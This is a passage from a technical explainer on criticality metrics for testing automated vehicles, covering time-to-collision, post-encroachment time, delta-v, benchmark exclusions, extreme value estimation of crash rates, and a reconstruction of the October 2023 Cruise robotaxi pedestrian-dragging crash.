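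Other metrics handle this case better. A predictive version of PET compares the two arrival times and gives 0.6 s. Time to closest encounter is the time until the predicted distance between two road users is smallest. Here it is 2.9 s, with 2.7 m between the bumper and the middle of the bicycle at that point. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception systems, adds this metric to TTC to catch near misses.

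These calculations still assume that nobody changes speed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they can understate the risk when road users accelerate or brake. It adds a test for overlap between the areas that two road users could reach.

### Conflicts between other road users

To score a scene for the ego vehicle, a tester usually pairs it with each other road user in turn and keeps the worst result. Westhofen and colleagues distinguish this from a score for the whole scene:

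ego score = worst value of κ(ego, j) over all other road users j

scene score = worst value of κ(i, j) over all pairs i ≠ j

Suppose the ego vehicle and another car are driving side by side at 10 m/s in neighbouring lanes, and a pedestrian is standing in the other car's lane, 10 m ahead of it. The TTC between the other car and the pedestrian is 1 s, and the required deceleration is 5 m/s². The ego vehicle is not on course to hit anyone, so its own TTC is infinite. A careful human driver would slow down anyway, because the other car may swerve or may throw the pedestrian into the ego vehicle's lane. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path.

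The scene score does register the pedestrian, but it also includes many pairs that have no bearing on the ego vehicle. With 20 road users there are 190 pairs, of which only 19 include the ego vehicle. Papers vary widely in which pairs they use. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings of junctions with traffic lights, considers pairs of moving motor vehicles, motorcycles and bicycles whose outlines come within 20 m of each other, but leaves out pedestrians. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark with scenarios written by language models, computes TTC only between the ego vehicle and the nearest vehicle ahead.

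### What the object is, and how badly contact would hurt

A car approaching an obstacle at 15 m/s from 45 m away has a TTC of 3 s and a required deceleration of 2.5 m/s², whether the obstacle is a cardboard box, a child or a lorry.

Crash researchers estimate severity with a different quantity, delta-v, which is the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. For a car of mass m₁ that runs into a stationary object of mass m₂ and stays in contact with it,

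Δv = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Westhofen and colleagues cite a model by Joksch that puts the chance of a death in a two-vehicle collision at about (Δv / 31.74 m/s)⁴. When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary car of the same weight at 15 m/s, its Δv is 7.5 m/s and the chance is 0.3%. If it hits a stationary 15-tonne lorry at the same speed, its Δv is 13.6 m/s and the chance is 3.4%, about eleven times as high, although the TTC before the collision is the same.

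Delta-v can itself mislead if the tester computes it only for the car. When the same car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the car's speed changes by 0.7 m/s and the pedestrian's by 14.3 m/s. Foretellix's tool grades collisions between vehicles by delta-v, but collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, by the vehicle's speed.

Some metrics combine closeness and severity in one number. The conflict index estimates the energy a collision would release and reduces it exponentially as PET grows. It requires the masses of both road users. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several variants of TTC that take severity into account. One of them, the crash index, estimates severity from relative speeds and accelerations, which can be the same for a cardboard box and a child.

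The object classes in use can be coarse. In nuPlan, a planner scores zero for a scenario if it is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. If it is at fault in hitting one traffic cone or "generic object", its score is halved. NAVSIM, which uses the same recordings to benchmark end-to-end planners, has the same rule (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024, *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*). If the labels class a steel gate as a generic object, driving into it lowers the score no more than knocking over a cone.

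### Standstill and contact

TTC is infinite when the gap to an obstacle is not closing, even if the gap is very short. Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped with a person lying 0.5 m in front of its bumper. Its TTC is infinite and its required deceleration is zero, just as on an empty road. If the car accelerates forward at 1 m/s², it reaches the person after one second. A version of TTC that includes acceleration would become finite only once the car had begun to accelerate.

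The formulas no longer work after contact. If the car drags the person along, the gap and the closing speed are both zero, so TTC and required deceleration both become 0/0, and the programmer has to decide what to report. Ansys's code returns a TTC of zero for as long as the outlines overlap. According to its documentation, nuPlan (2023) counts a collision once, at first contact, and then removes the object from all later scoring. The Autoware scores also exclude objects that the car has already hit from the TTC calculation.

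Many simulated tests end at the first collision. Whether or not a test does, a car that hits someone and stays put gets the same score as one that hits someone, stops and then drives on over them. The collision has already ruined the score, so this makes little difference to a developer who only wants to know whether the car crashed, but anyone estimating how much harm a crash would do needs to know what the car did next.

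A metric's design partly determines how it behaves at standstill. In one test from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, a metric based on braking fell as the threat receded, while one based on the areas the vehicles could reach stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped.

### Leaving the road and breaking traffic rules

TTC and required deceleration miss hazards that don't involve another road user. A car travelling at 20 m/s and heading 2° towards the roadside drifts sideways at 0.7 m/s. If it is 1 m from the edge, it will leave the road in 1.4 s. With no one else nearby, its TTC is infinite and its required deceleration is zero, which are the safest possible values. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction gets the same values.

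The mathematics allows a developer to measure these things. Westhofen and colleagues describe time to zebra, a metric that measures the time until a vehicle reaches a pedestrian crossing, and note that it can be extended to any object or conflict area. Applied to the edge of the road, it would give 1.4 s in the example. Another metric in their survey counts entering a non-drivable area as a collision.

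Benchmarks tend to use separate rule checks instead. In nuPlan, a planner scores zero for a scenario if any corner of the car goes more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area, or if the car covers more than 6 m against the direction of traffic within a second. Speeding lowers the score. The Autoware version also checks whether the car crosses a stop line when the signal requires it to stop. Dauner and colleagues tried a traffic-light check for NAVSIM but left it out, because the labels often made it look as if the human driver had run a red light.

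These scores work well for measuring outcomes. A developer can use them to detect that the car left the road, but not to find the recorded scenes where a new version of the software is likely to drive off it.

### Slow approaches

TTC registers stationary objects such as walls, even at low speed, if they are on the list, and often does so too readily. The car at walking pace, for example, had a TTC of 1 s although it needed only gentle braking.

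The same thing happens in almost any careful stop close to an obstacle. Suppose a car brakes at a constant rate a and comes to rest a distance g short of a wall. When it still has x metres to travel, its speed is √(2ax) and its gap is x + g, so

TTC = (x + g) / √(2ax)

This is smallest when x = g, where it equals

lowest TTC = √(2g / a)

The formula does not depend on the starting speed, provided the car begins braking at least g metres before it comes to rest. A driver who parks 0.3 m from a wall while braking gently at 0.5 m/s² reaches a TTC of 1.1 s. One who stops 2 m behind a queue while braking at 2 m/s² reaches 1.4 s. Both are below the common threshold of 1.5 s. To keep TTC above 3 s, the parking driver would have to stop 2.25 m from the wall. Required deceleration, by contrast, never exceeds the driver's actual deceleration.

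Such encounters can dominate a set of low TTC values. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) compared encounters between two moving road users with encounters in which one was stationary. In three of the video sequences it examined, encounters with a stationary road user had more influence on the overall distribution of lowest TTCs. *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data* (2025), which presents another set of recordings, describes typical parking as low-risk and collects parking manoeuvres separately from the critical events it finds with TTC and PET. It also notes that automated parking systems often struggle with the geometry, so parking manoeuvres are worth testing even when they score low for danger.

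### Speed floors and exclusions in the tools

Most tools calculate time-to-collision (TTC) only for certain encounters. Some restrictions suppress false alarms, and others assign blame or reduce noise in the data, but each can also exclude a real hazard.

| Tool | What it leaves out of TTC | A hazard that can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Objects behind; objects alongside, unless the car straddles lanes or is in an intersection; objects already hit | A cyclist drifting into the side of the car |
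| Autoware Foundation | Moments when the car is slower than 0.005 m/s; unknown objects; objects already hit | A chain that the classifier cannot name |
| *SinD 2.0* | Pedestrians; road users that barely move; closing speeds up to 0.5 m/s | A broken-down car |
| *AgentDrive* | Everything except the nearest vehicle ahead | A cyclist crossing from the side |
| Ansys | Everything not on the list of moving objects | A closed gate |

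Autoware's floor of 5 mm/s removes only moments when the car has practically stopped, so it hardly affects parking. *SinD 2.0* sets much stricter limits, excluding any road user that travels no more than 2 m or never exceeds 0.5 m/s during the recording. A car approaching a broken-down vehicle at 15 m/s from 30 m away has a TTC of 2 s and needs to brake at 3.75 m/s², but the filter discards the pair because the broken-down vehicle never moved. At a junction with traffic lights, the same filter also removes many harmless parked cars. The separate floor on closing speed removes few slow manoeuvres, since a car approaching an obstacle 1 m away at 1 m/s is above the floor and has a TTC of 1 s.

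nuPlan and NAVSIM don't need a high speed floor because they set the limit for TTC very low, at 0.95 s and 0.9 s. The driver who parks 0.3 m from the wall in the example above would pass both. The cost appears at high speed. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 30 m/s has a TTC of 0.95 s when it is 28.5 m away, and would then need to brake at 15.8 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can deliver. On a motorway, a limit this low is useful for marking a planner down after the event, but it comes too late to identify a situation that the planner could still have handled by braking.

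NAVSIM also filters scenes, but without requiring a minimum speed. Dauner and colleagues simulate a car that drives straight on at constant speed for 4 s. If it would score more than 80 out of 100, they discard the scene as trivial. This policy averages 78.7 over the unfiltered training data, which shows how little most recorded moments demand of a planner. The filter also removes scenes in which the human driver scores below 80. After filtering, the constant-speed policy's average falls to 22.4.

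This is a better test of triviality than a low required deceleration. A car that kept going straight and hit a gate could score at most 50, so the filter would keep the scene even if the car could have stopped gently. But if the labelling software missed the gate, the simulated car passes through it, and the filter may discard the scene as trivial.

A developer can also combine metrics to remove the false alarms, for instance by requiring both a TTC below 1.5 s and a required deceleration above 3.4 m/s². Westhofen and colleagues describe one such metric, which counts the required acceleration only if the road users are predicted to reach the same point at nearly the same time. A combined limit would exclude nearly all parking, but also a slow approach to a person lying on the ground, where the car can easily stop if the system recognises the person but can kill them if it doesn't.

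### How far a suite of metrics helps

Few specialists would defend using only one metric. Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several, and most of the omissions above seem less serious when a good set is used together. Time to closest encounter handles many cases where paths cross. Scoring every pair of road users covers conflicts that don't involve the vehicle being tested, and delta-v adds an estimate of how severe a collision would be. With an accurate map, a developer can also include the edge of the road, stop lines and the direction of traffic.

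A suite can also cover more than movement. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes software that applies logical rules to recorded traffic to find circumstances associated with danger. In one recording from Aachen, a car approached a junction while parked vehicles hid a pedestrian. The driver braked hard, but just below the 4.61 m/s² threshold for strong braking, so the strong-braking rule did not flag the scene. Other rules detected that the car and the pedestrian were hidden from each other and that their relative speed was high.

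Adding metrics also adds false alarms. If each of five metrics independently flags 2% of harmless scenes, together they flag 9.6%. A developer then has to run more tests or tighten the limits, though a suite of metrics may well be worth the extra work.

The dependence on the object list is harder to remove. Every metric in the suite takes its positions from the same list, so none can account for an object the list omits. In a simulator, the developer can list every object, but the simulation contains only the objects someone thought to include. In recorded traffic, the labelling software may overlook the same unusual objects as the system under test, since both learned from examples. Standstill and contact also need special treatment. For example, a suite that drops an object after the first impact cannot score a second impact.

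Even a perfect list describes the road users, not the system that has to detect them. Westhofen and colleagues deliberately treat traffic participants as black boxes and leave the testing of perception components to other metrics. If a pedestrian is standing 60 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the required deceleration is 1.9 m/s², whether the pedestrian's coat is white or black. But if the detector recognises the white coat at once and the black one only at 15 m, the car will need to brake at 7.5 m/s² for the pedestrian in black. Position, speed, class and mass are the same in both scenes, so a suite built on those four quantities gives them the same selection score.

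## Near misses and crashes in human traffic

There is evidence that gaps and closing speeds indicate crash risk for human drivers. Westhofen and colleagues urge great care in applying early metrics such as time-to-collision (TTC) to automated driving, because researchers designed these metrics to analyse human behaviour. How much of the evidence applies to automated driving depends on why the metrics work for human drivers.

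### One scale from near miss to crash

The traffic-conflict idea is that near misses and crashes lie on one scale. At one end, road users pass each other with room to spare. Further along, somebody has to brake or swerve, and at the far end they do so too late and crash. The same causes, such as a short gap or a glance at a phone, move an encounter toward the crash end, so a junction with many near misses should also have many crashes. *HERMES* (2026), which proposes a way to predict conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, states the premise that conflicts and crashes share related failure mechanisms.

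*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions that Guo and colleagues proposed for using near-crashes in place of crashes when studying distracted drivers. The two kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Researchers have mostly tested the correlation, because comparing causes requires detailed crash investigations.

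### Hard braking and crash records

Li, Shahane and colleagues compared ten years of police-reported crashes with recent hard braking by cars using Google's Android Auto, on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. In both states, segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates, even after the researchers controlled for road type, ramps and the number of lanes.

The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, a segment with 100 times the hard-braking rate of another would have nearly three times the crash rate in Virginia, but only about 10% more in California. Still, at one freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an on-ramp and an off-ramp are 100 m apart, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. The site had more than 80 crashes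 in ten years.

These results support using near misses to find dangerous roads. They are weaker evidence about individual encounters, because a road can have near misses of one kind and crashes of another. Hard braking also depends on the driver noticing the danger, so a driver who hits a stopped car without ever noticing it will have a recorded crash but no recorded hard braking.

Reviews of the wider literature are cautious too. *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures* (Arun, Haque and colleagues, 2021) found that the thresholds for a conflict vary with the traffic environment and the application, and called for more work linking conflicts to crashes. *Conflict-Based Models for Real-Time Crash Risk Assessment* (Jackai, Feudjio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies but could not pool their results, because the studies had no standard outcome measure and used very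 different methods. It lists validation and transfer between settings among the field's remaining gaps.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Researchers use extreme value theory to estimate a crash rate for a particular vehicle, because a correlation between places does not give one. Civil engineers first applied this branch of statistics to rare loads on structures. An engineer designing a sea wall may need to know how high the water will rise once in 500 years but have only 50 years of records. The engineer fits a curve to the highest levels on record and extends it to higher ones.

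For driving, the water level becomes a criticality metric and the top of the wall becomes a collision. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describes two ways to pick the extreme values. One takes the worst value in each block of time. The other takes every peak beyond a threshold u, which usually wastes less data. For peaks over a threshold, the chance that a peak above u also exceeds some higher value x is approximately

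P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from fitting the curve to the data. If ξ is positive, the tail has no upper limit, and very extreme events are rare but possible. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at u + σ/|ξ|, and the model treats anything beyond that point as impossible. If a vehicle has k peaks over the threshold in D kilometres, and x is the value at which a collision occurs, the estimated distance between collisions is

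D / (k × P(X > x | X > u))

A low threshold gives plenty of data, but most of it comes from ordinary driving. Setting the threshold high leaves only the most dangerous encounters, and there may be too few of them to determine the curve.

### How far the estimate depends on the metric

In *TRUST-ME*, Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018) tested the method as a way to validate automated vehicles, using about 250,000 km driven by human test drivers, mainly in Germany and Sweden. They looked only at rear-end collisions and compared two metrics, TTC and the brake threat number. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the hardest braking the car can manage, here taken as 9.82 m/s². At a value of 1, braking alone can only just prevent contact.

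| Metric | Threshold for a peak | Estimated distance between rear-end collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Brake threat number | 0.17 (1.7 m/s²) | 3 million km |
| Brake threat number | 0.206 (2.0 m/s²) | 1.5 million km |
| Brake threat number | 0.26 (2.6 m/s²) | 5.7 million km |
| Brake threat number | 0.351 (3.4 m/s²) | Over 10 billion km |
| TTC | 2.43 to 2.48 s | No collision, ever |

From German crash statistics, Nilsson and colleagues calculated a true figure of 3.85 million km, close to two of the estimates. That is probably double the correct figure. They halved the number of rear-end collisions because each involves two vehicles, but only one of the two runs into the other. Without the halving, the figure is 1.9 million km. The estimate of 3 million km has a 90% confidence interval of 1.2 to 8.4 million km, so it is compatible with either figure.

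The three lower thresholds are all below 3 m/s², so most of the encounters behind those estimates were kinematically mild. Even fairly ordinary encounters seem to provide information about human rear-end crashes, which is some of the best evidence for the metrics.

The estimate of over 10 billion km is based only on the most dangerous encounters. Several of these clustered around a brake threat number of 0.55, or 5.4 m/s². Nilsson and colleagues suggest this is because trained, rested test drivers avoid getting much closer to a crash. The data are too sparse to show whether such drivers really crash so rarely, since only about 0.1% of the peaks exceed the highest threshold.

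With TTC, the fitted shape parameter was negative and the tail ended before contact, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, probably because TTC is biased towards slow encounters. Most of the 1,000 lowest values occurred below 10 m/s, where a low TTC is often harmless. Nilsson and colleagues describe a similar failure in an earlier analysis of the 100-Car Study, an American project that recorded everyday driving. The rear-end collision rate estimated from TTC values in near-collisions was 175 times lower than the actual rate, although poor radar data left only 29 usable near-collisions.

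TTC has worked better in tasks it suits, such as overtaking, where it directly measures the time a driver has to get back into lane. Nine of nearly 1,300 overtaking manoeuvres in a driving simulator ended in head-on collisions, and an estimate from the TTCs of the others came close to that number.

A good metric can greatly reduce the driving needed to estimate how often collisions happen. From one of their fits, Nilsson and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that the test drivers would average more than 3.74 million km between collisions. Reaching the same conclusion by counting collisions would take 11.2 million km without a collision, about 45 times the distance in their data. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, applying the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars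 to estimate the mean time between failures.

Åsljung has also used the method in simulation to monitor a fleet after release. The vehicles used adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, and other cars cut in front of them. Extrapolating from near misses stopped unsafe software much sooner than waiting for collisions. But using a brake threat number based on predicted movements gave a failure count four times as high as using one calculated afterwards from what happened. Åsljung checked the method against real crash statistics only for human drivers, because no complete automated driving system was available.

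### When crashes and near misses have different causes

Extrapolation works only if crashes arise by the same process as near misses, which is not always true even for human drivers. In the 100-Car data, almost all the collisions happened in slow-moving traffic and the near-collisions in free-flowing traffic. Nilsson and colleagues also give the example of a heart attack at the wheel, which can cause a crash without any earlier close calls.

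Many faults in learned components fit the assumption. Suppose a car at 15 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle, and its detector recognises such obstacles at varying distances. The shorter the distance, the harder the car has to brake, and if it is less than about 11.5 m, even braking at 9.82 m/s² will not prevent a collision. If the distance varies smoothly from one encounter to the next, the car will make many hard stops for every collision, and the distribution of those stops will show how often to expect a collision. Nilsson and colleagues also expect late detection to show up in the metric.

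The same reasoning applies to a tracker that slightly misjudges speed, or a planner that accepts gaps a little too short. A detector that recognises an object in some camera frames and loses it in others will also tend to cause late stops. These faults may well be common. In the merging and crossing tests by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, most failures came near the limit where a system must choose between waiting and going, which is also where near misses should be most frequent.

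The assumption fails when a detector never recognises a certain kind of stationary object. The car drives normally until it hits the object, so there are no late stops to count. Its other encounters show how well it brakes for objects it recognises, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it will meet one it does not recognise. The same problem arises when the software detects an object but classes it as harmless, for example by mistaking a steel gate for steam.

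Suppose late braking causes one collision every 3 million km, and an all-or-nothing fault of this kind causes another every 3 million km. The near misses reflect only the late braking, so the estimated collision rate will be half the true one. A field test of 250,000 km has about an 8% chance of including a collision from the fault. The other 92% of such tests would contain no evidence of the fault. To rule out a fault this frequent with 95% confidence, the developer would need 9 million km without such a collision, so the method saves no driving for this kind of fault.

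Moving road users are an intermediate case, because timing alone can prevent a collision. Suppose a car that never recognises cyclists drives at 10 m/s across the path of a cyclist riding at 5 m/s. If the car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and the bicycle 1.8 m long and 0.6 m wide, the car blocks the bicycle's path for 0.51 s and the bicycle blocks the car's for 0.72 s. They collide if these periods overlap, which happens for a 1.23 s range of arrival times. Arrival times less than 1 s outside this range on either side, a further 2 s in total, produce a near miss with a post-encroachment time (PET) of less than 1 s.

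If arrival times are random and nobody reacts, there are about 1.6 near misses for every collision. The 100-Car Study recorded 384 rear-end near-collisions and 14 collisions, or 27 to one, although it defined near-collisions differently. A system that fails to detect cyclists would therefore produce some near misses as a warning, but far fewer per collision than a human driver who brakes late. Cyclists who swerve or stop would add more. A car that mistakes a red light for green would also have some near misses at a busy junction, but none at an empty one.

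A developer can also fail to record near misses by relying on the system's own sensors. Nilsson and colleagues checked the 600 most extreme peaks for each metric on video and removed false ones, but such a check cannot restore an encounter that the sensors never registered. A separate set of sensors, or people reviewing video of ordinary driving, could recover the near misses with cyclists. For the stationary object, they would at most find cases where the car happened to pass close by.

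Åsljung argues that a good metric should give some indication of threat for every possible cause of failure. When the cause is an unrecognised object, that means measuring what the detector missed or nearly missed.

### Recordings of human drivers

The same problem affects the choice of tests, because developers often take them from recordings of human traffic. Automated tools make these tests easy to find. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for traffic research, supplies precalculated PET, required deceleration and TTC-based measures for its recordings, so researchers can label risky encounters without watching the video.

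Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, object that situations critical for a human driver need not be critical for an automated vehicle. A driver looking at a phone may come within a metre of a slowing car that a radar would have tracked throughout. Replaying that scene tests the software on a mistake it may not make. A collection of human near misses and crashes also leaves out scenes that people handle easily but the detector cannot.

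Despite this objection, human near misses remain good tests when a learned system would face the same difficulty. If a van cuts in 10 m ahead, the physics is the same whoever is driving. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry is invisible to both a person and a camera.

Ponn and colleagues propose separating the terms "critical" and "challenging", which the literature tends to mix up. "Critical" describes how a particular vehicle behaved in a scenario, so a tester can judge it only after the test. "Challenging" describes how difficult the scenario itself is, which a tester can judge beforehand without knowing the vehicle.

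Researchers tried to measure difficulty in drone recordings of 110,507 vehicles on a highway. They removed the 500 vehicles with no others around them, then another 42,552 scenarios in which no other vehicle would force the ego vehicle to react. They scored the remaining 67,455 on 13 attributes, such as how much of the view other vehicles blocked and how predictable their movements were. They weighted the attributes using surveys of experts in automated-vehicle safety.

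This score does not depend on how well a human driver coped, but it still depends on human judgement of what is hard. All 13 attributes concern the vehicles on the road, so low sun has no effect on the score. Difficulty also cannot be fully independent of a system with learned parts, because one detector may easily detect a white trailer that another misses. The filter discards scenes in which no other vehicle requires the system to react, but a detector that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle can make the car brake hard in those scenes.

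## The Cruise pedestrian-dragging crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, but a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

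Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with one of its regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission, with much of the technical detail blacked out. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced together the scattered timings. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that the documents show Cruise in the best possible light, since Cruise paid for them. They still contain enough times and speeds to calculate criticality metrics for most of the crash.

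| Time from contact | Event | Cruise car's speed | Score for the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps onto the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph | See next row |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph | PET about 2.5 to 3 s |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph | TTC infinite |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph | TTC infinite |
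| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph | TTC 0.8 s, required deceleration 5.2 m/s² |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph | TTC zero |
| +1.78 s | It stops | 0 | No usable value |
| +1.83 s | It moves off and drags her | Up to 7.7 mph | No usable value |
| +8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 | No usable value |

### The crossing

The Cruise car and the Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, and both pulled away when it turned green. The woman was crossing on the far side of the junction. She spent 2.6 seconds in the Cruise car's lane, and the car more than doubled its speed during that time because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived.

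The Nissan hit her on the crosswalk 2.4 s after she had left the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car was slightly behind the Nissan, so its post-encroachment time (PET) was about 2.5 to 3 s, a normal interaction on Várhelyi's scale. (The 5.3 s between her leaving the lane and the Cruise car hitting her is not a PET, because the car hit her further down the street.)

The required deceleration was also low. When she left the lane, the car was at least 17 m from the crosswalk, judging by its speeds over the next few seconds. If she had stopped in its lane at that moment, the car could have avoided her by braking at about 1.1 m/s².

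Koopman nevertheless considers the acceleration a mistake that may have broken the law. California requires a driver approaching someone on a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect them. The extra speed mattered five seconds later. Stopping within the 6.55 m that the car eventually had required braking at 5.2 m/s² from 18.4 mph, but would have required only 2.8 m/s² from 13.5 mph. A car that held the lower speed would also have been further back. In this phase, a simple check against the traffic code would have flagged behaviour that scores as harmless on all three metrics.

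### The collision in the next lane

The woman stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. 4.8 seconds before contact, the Cruise car's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either of them would enter the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

A criticality score for the Cruise car has the same gap, because nobody was in the car's path and its time to collision (TTC) was therefore infinite. Scoring every pair of road users would have given some warning. If the Nissan accelerated at a constant rate from 15 mph, its TTC to the woman fell below 1.5 s about four seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

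Four seconds was plenty of time to stop. The next table shows how hard the Cruise car would have had to brake to stop before the point where it hit her, depending on when it began braking. The third distance comes from Exponent, and the others are calculated from the car's speed.

| Braking begins when | Distance left | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits her (−2.9 s) | About 23 m | 1.3 m/s² |
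| She comes off the Nissan (−1.17 s) | About 10 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| She lands in the lane (−0.78 s) | 6.55 m | 5.2 m/s² |
| The car actually sends a braking command (−0.25 s) | About 2 m | 17 m/s² |

Whether the situation was kinematically benign therefore depends on what counts as the hazard. The metrics treat a person in the car's lane as the hazard, and by that definition the situation was critical as soon as it arose. If the hazard is instead a person being hit by a car one lane away, which the Cruise car's cameras recorded, gentle braking would have been enough.

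Cruise employees took a similar view. According to Luu's detailed published notes on the documents, one employee called it an "insane hypothetical" after officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles asked whether the car should have anticipated the Nissan's behaviour. Koopman (2024), however, argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. It would be enough for the car to slow down whenever someone nearby is about to be hit, without the developer having to predict where the person will land.

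### The first contact

By the time the woman landed in its lane, the Cruise car was doing 18.4 mph, or 8.2 m/s. With 6.55 m to go, the scores were

TTC = 6.55 / 8.2 = 0.8 s

required deceleration = 8.2² / (2 × 6.55) = 5.2 m/s²

The TTC is below 1 s, the strictest limit in Westhofen's catalogue. The required deceleration is just above the 5 m/s² that UN Regulation 157 sets for an emergency manoeuvre, and allowing for the time the brakes take to act would raise it further. A developer who filtered scenes by either metric would have kept this one.

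Exponent calculated that the car would just have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had requested braking 0.78 s before contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Yet Exponent's summary says that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened two seconds earlier. The calculation is more convincing, and the distances in the table above support it. However, *The Exponent Report on the Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a blog post that presents both statements together, acknowledges that stopping in time required a computer's reaction speed.

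Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allows 2 to 3 s to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 s to brake. These add up to more than the 2.9 s between the two impacts, but a braking car also takes longer to reach the same point. A driver who reacted to the first impact within 2 s would have had about 7.5 m left and could have stopped by braking at 4.4 m/s², but one who took 2.5 s would have hit her.

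The Cruise car took about half a second to respond after the pedestrian landed. Its collision checker predicted an impact 0.41 s before contact, and the braking command followed at 0.25 s before contact. Cruise later told regulators that the car "braked aggressively", but it slowed by only 0.5 mph before contact, and nearly all of the braking came afterward. Luu points out that Cruise redacted the timeline's entry for 0.81 s before contact, along with the data on how quickly the car could stop.

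### Why the car moved off again

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many kinds of collision and to stay where they were after others. The choice depended on what the car had hit, how severe the impact seemed and which side of the car was involved. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have kept the car in place.

The software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. It had been losing track of the woman since shortly after the Nissan hit her. In the last moments before contact, the lidar detected little of her except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classed the impact as a side collision and began pulling the car over.

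The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule for pulling over. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended after 20 because the left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a sign of a fault in the car.

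The sources disagree about where the woman was when the Cruise car hit her. Exponent says she was lying face down in the left part of the lane. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) likewise says that the Nissan propelled her onto the ground. Koopman believes she was at least partly on the Cruise car's bonnet before she went under it. He relies on an internal Cruise interview with a remote operator, who had watched a video and described her as "flung onto hood of AV". Neither that operator nor a colleague spoke to the outside investigators. The wheel ran over her 0.23 s after contact, and the car covered less than 2 m in that time, so she can't have been on the bonnet for long. The scores are the same either way, but a tester trying to reproduce the failure would need to know how much of her was visible to the lidar.

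### Which parts were learned

Exponent describes the car's prediction model as end-to-end deep learning. The model is a single neural network that forecasts the movements of other road users but doesn't plan the car's own. It contributed to the car's approach speed, but it correctly forecast that the woman would clear the lane, and its forecasts for her and the Nissan pointed towards the collision that followed. The planner failed to act on these forecasts. Cruise blacked out most of the planner's description, so it isn't public whether it followed hand-written rules.

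It is harder to tell whether the tracking errors came from a learned component. Detectors of this kind are usually learned, but Cruise blacked out the relevant pages too. After the collision, the error in the pedestrian's position made a difference, but losing the label "pedestrian" did not, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when choosing its response.

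A learned component may also have missed a last chance to prevent the dragging. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of a camera on the left side the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Koopman thinks its training data probably had no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. This is plausible, but nobody outside Cruise has been able to check the data.

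Human designers decided that the car should pull over after a side impact, and that it could do so without waiting for advice. The car sent a request for help to a remote operator but set off before anyone could answer. Koopman suggests that public complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced this design. The only reason given in the published documents is to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop after something has gone wrong.

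Errors in perception and in the map led the software to apply a rule that was dangerous in those circumstances, so calling the whole event a machine-learning failure would be misleading. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or a software fault. In safety engineering, a triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off a hazardous weakness in a system when nothing is broken. A person lying low and close to the bumper fits this definition well.

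### Testing after the first contact

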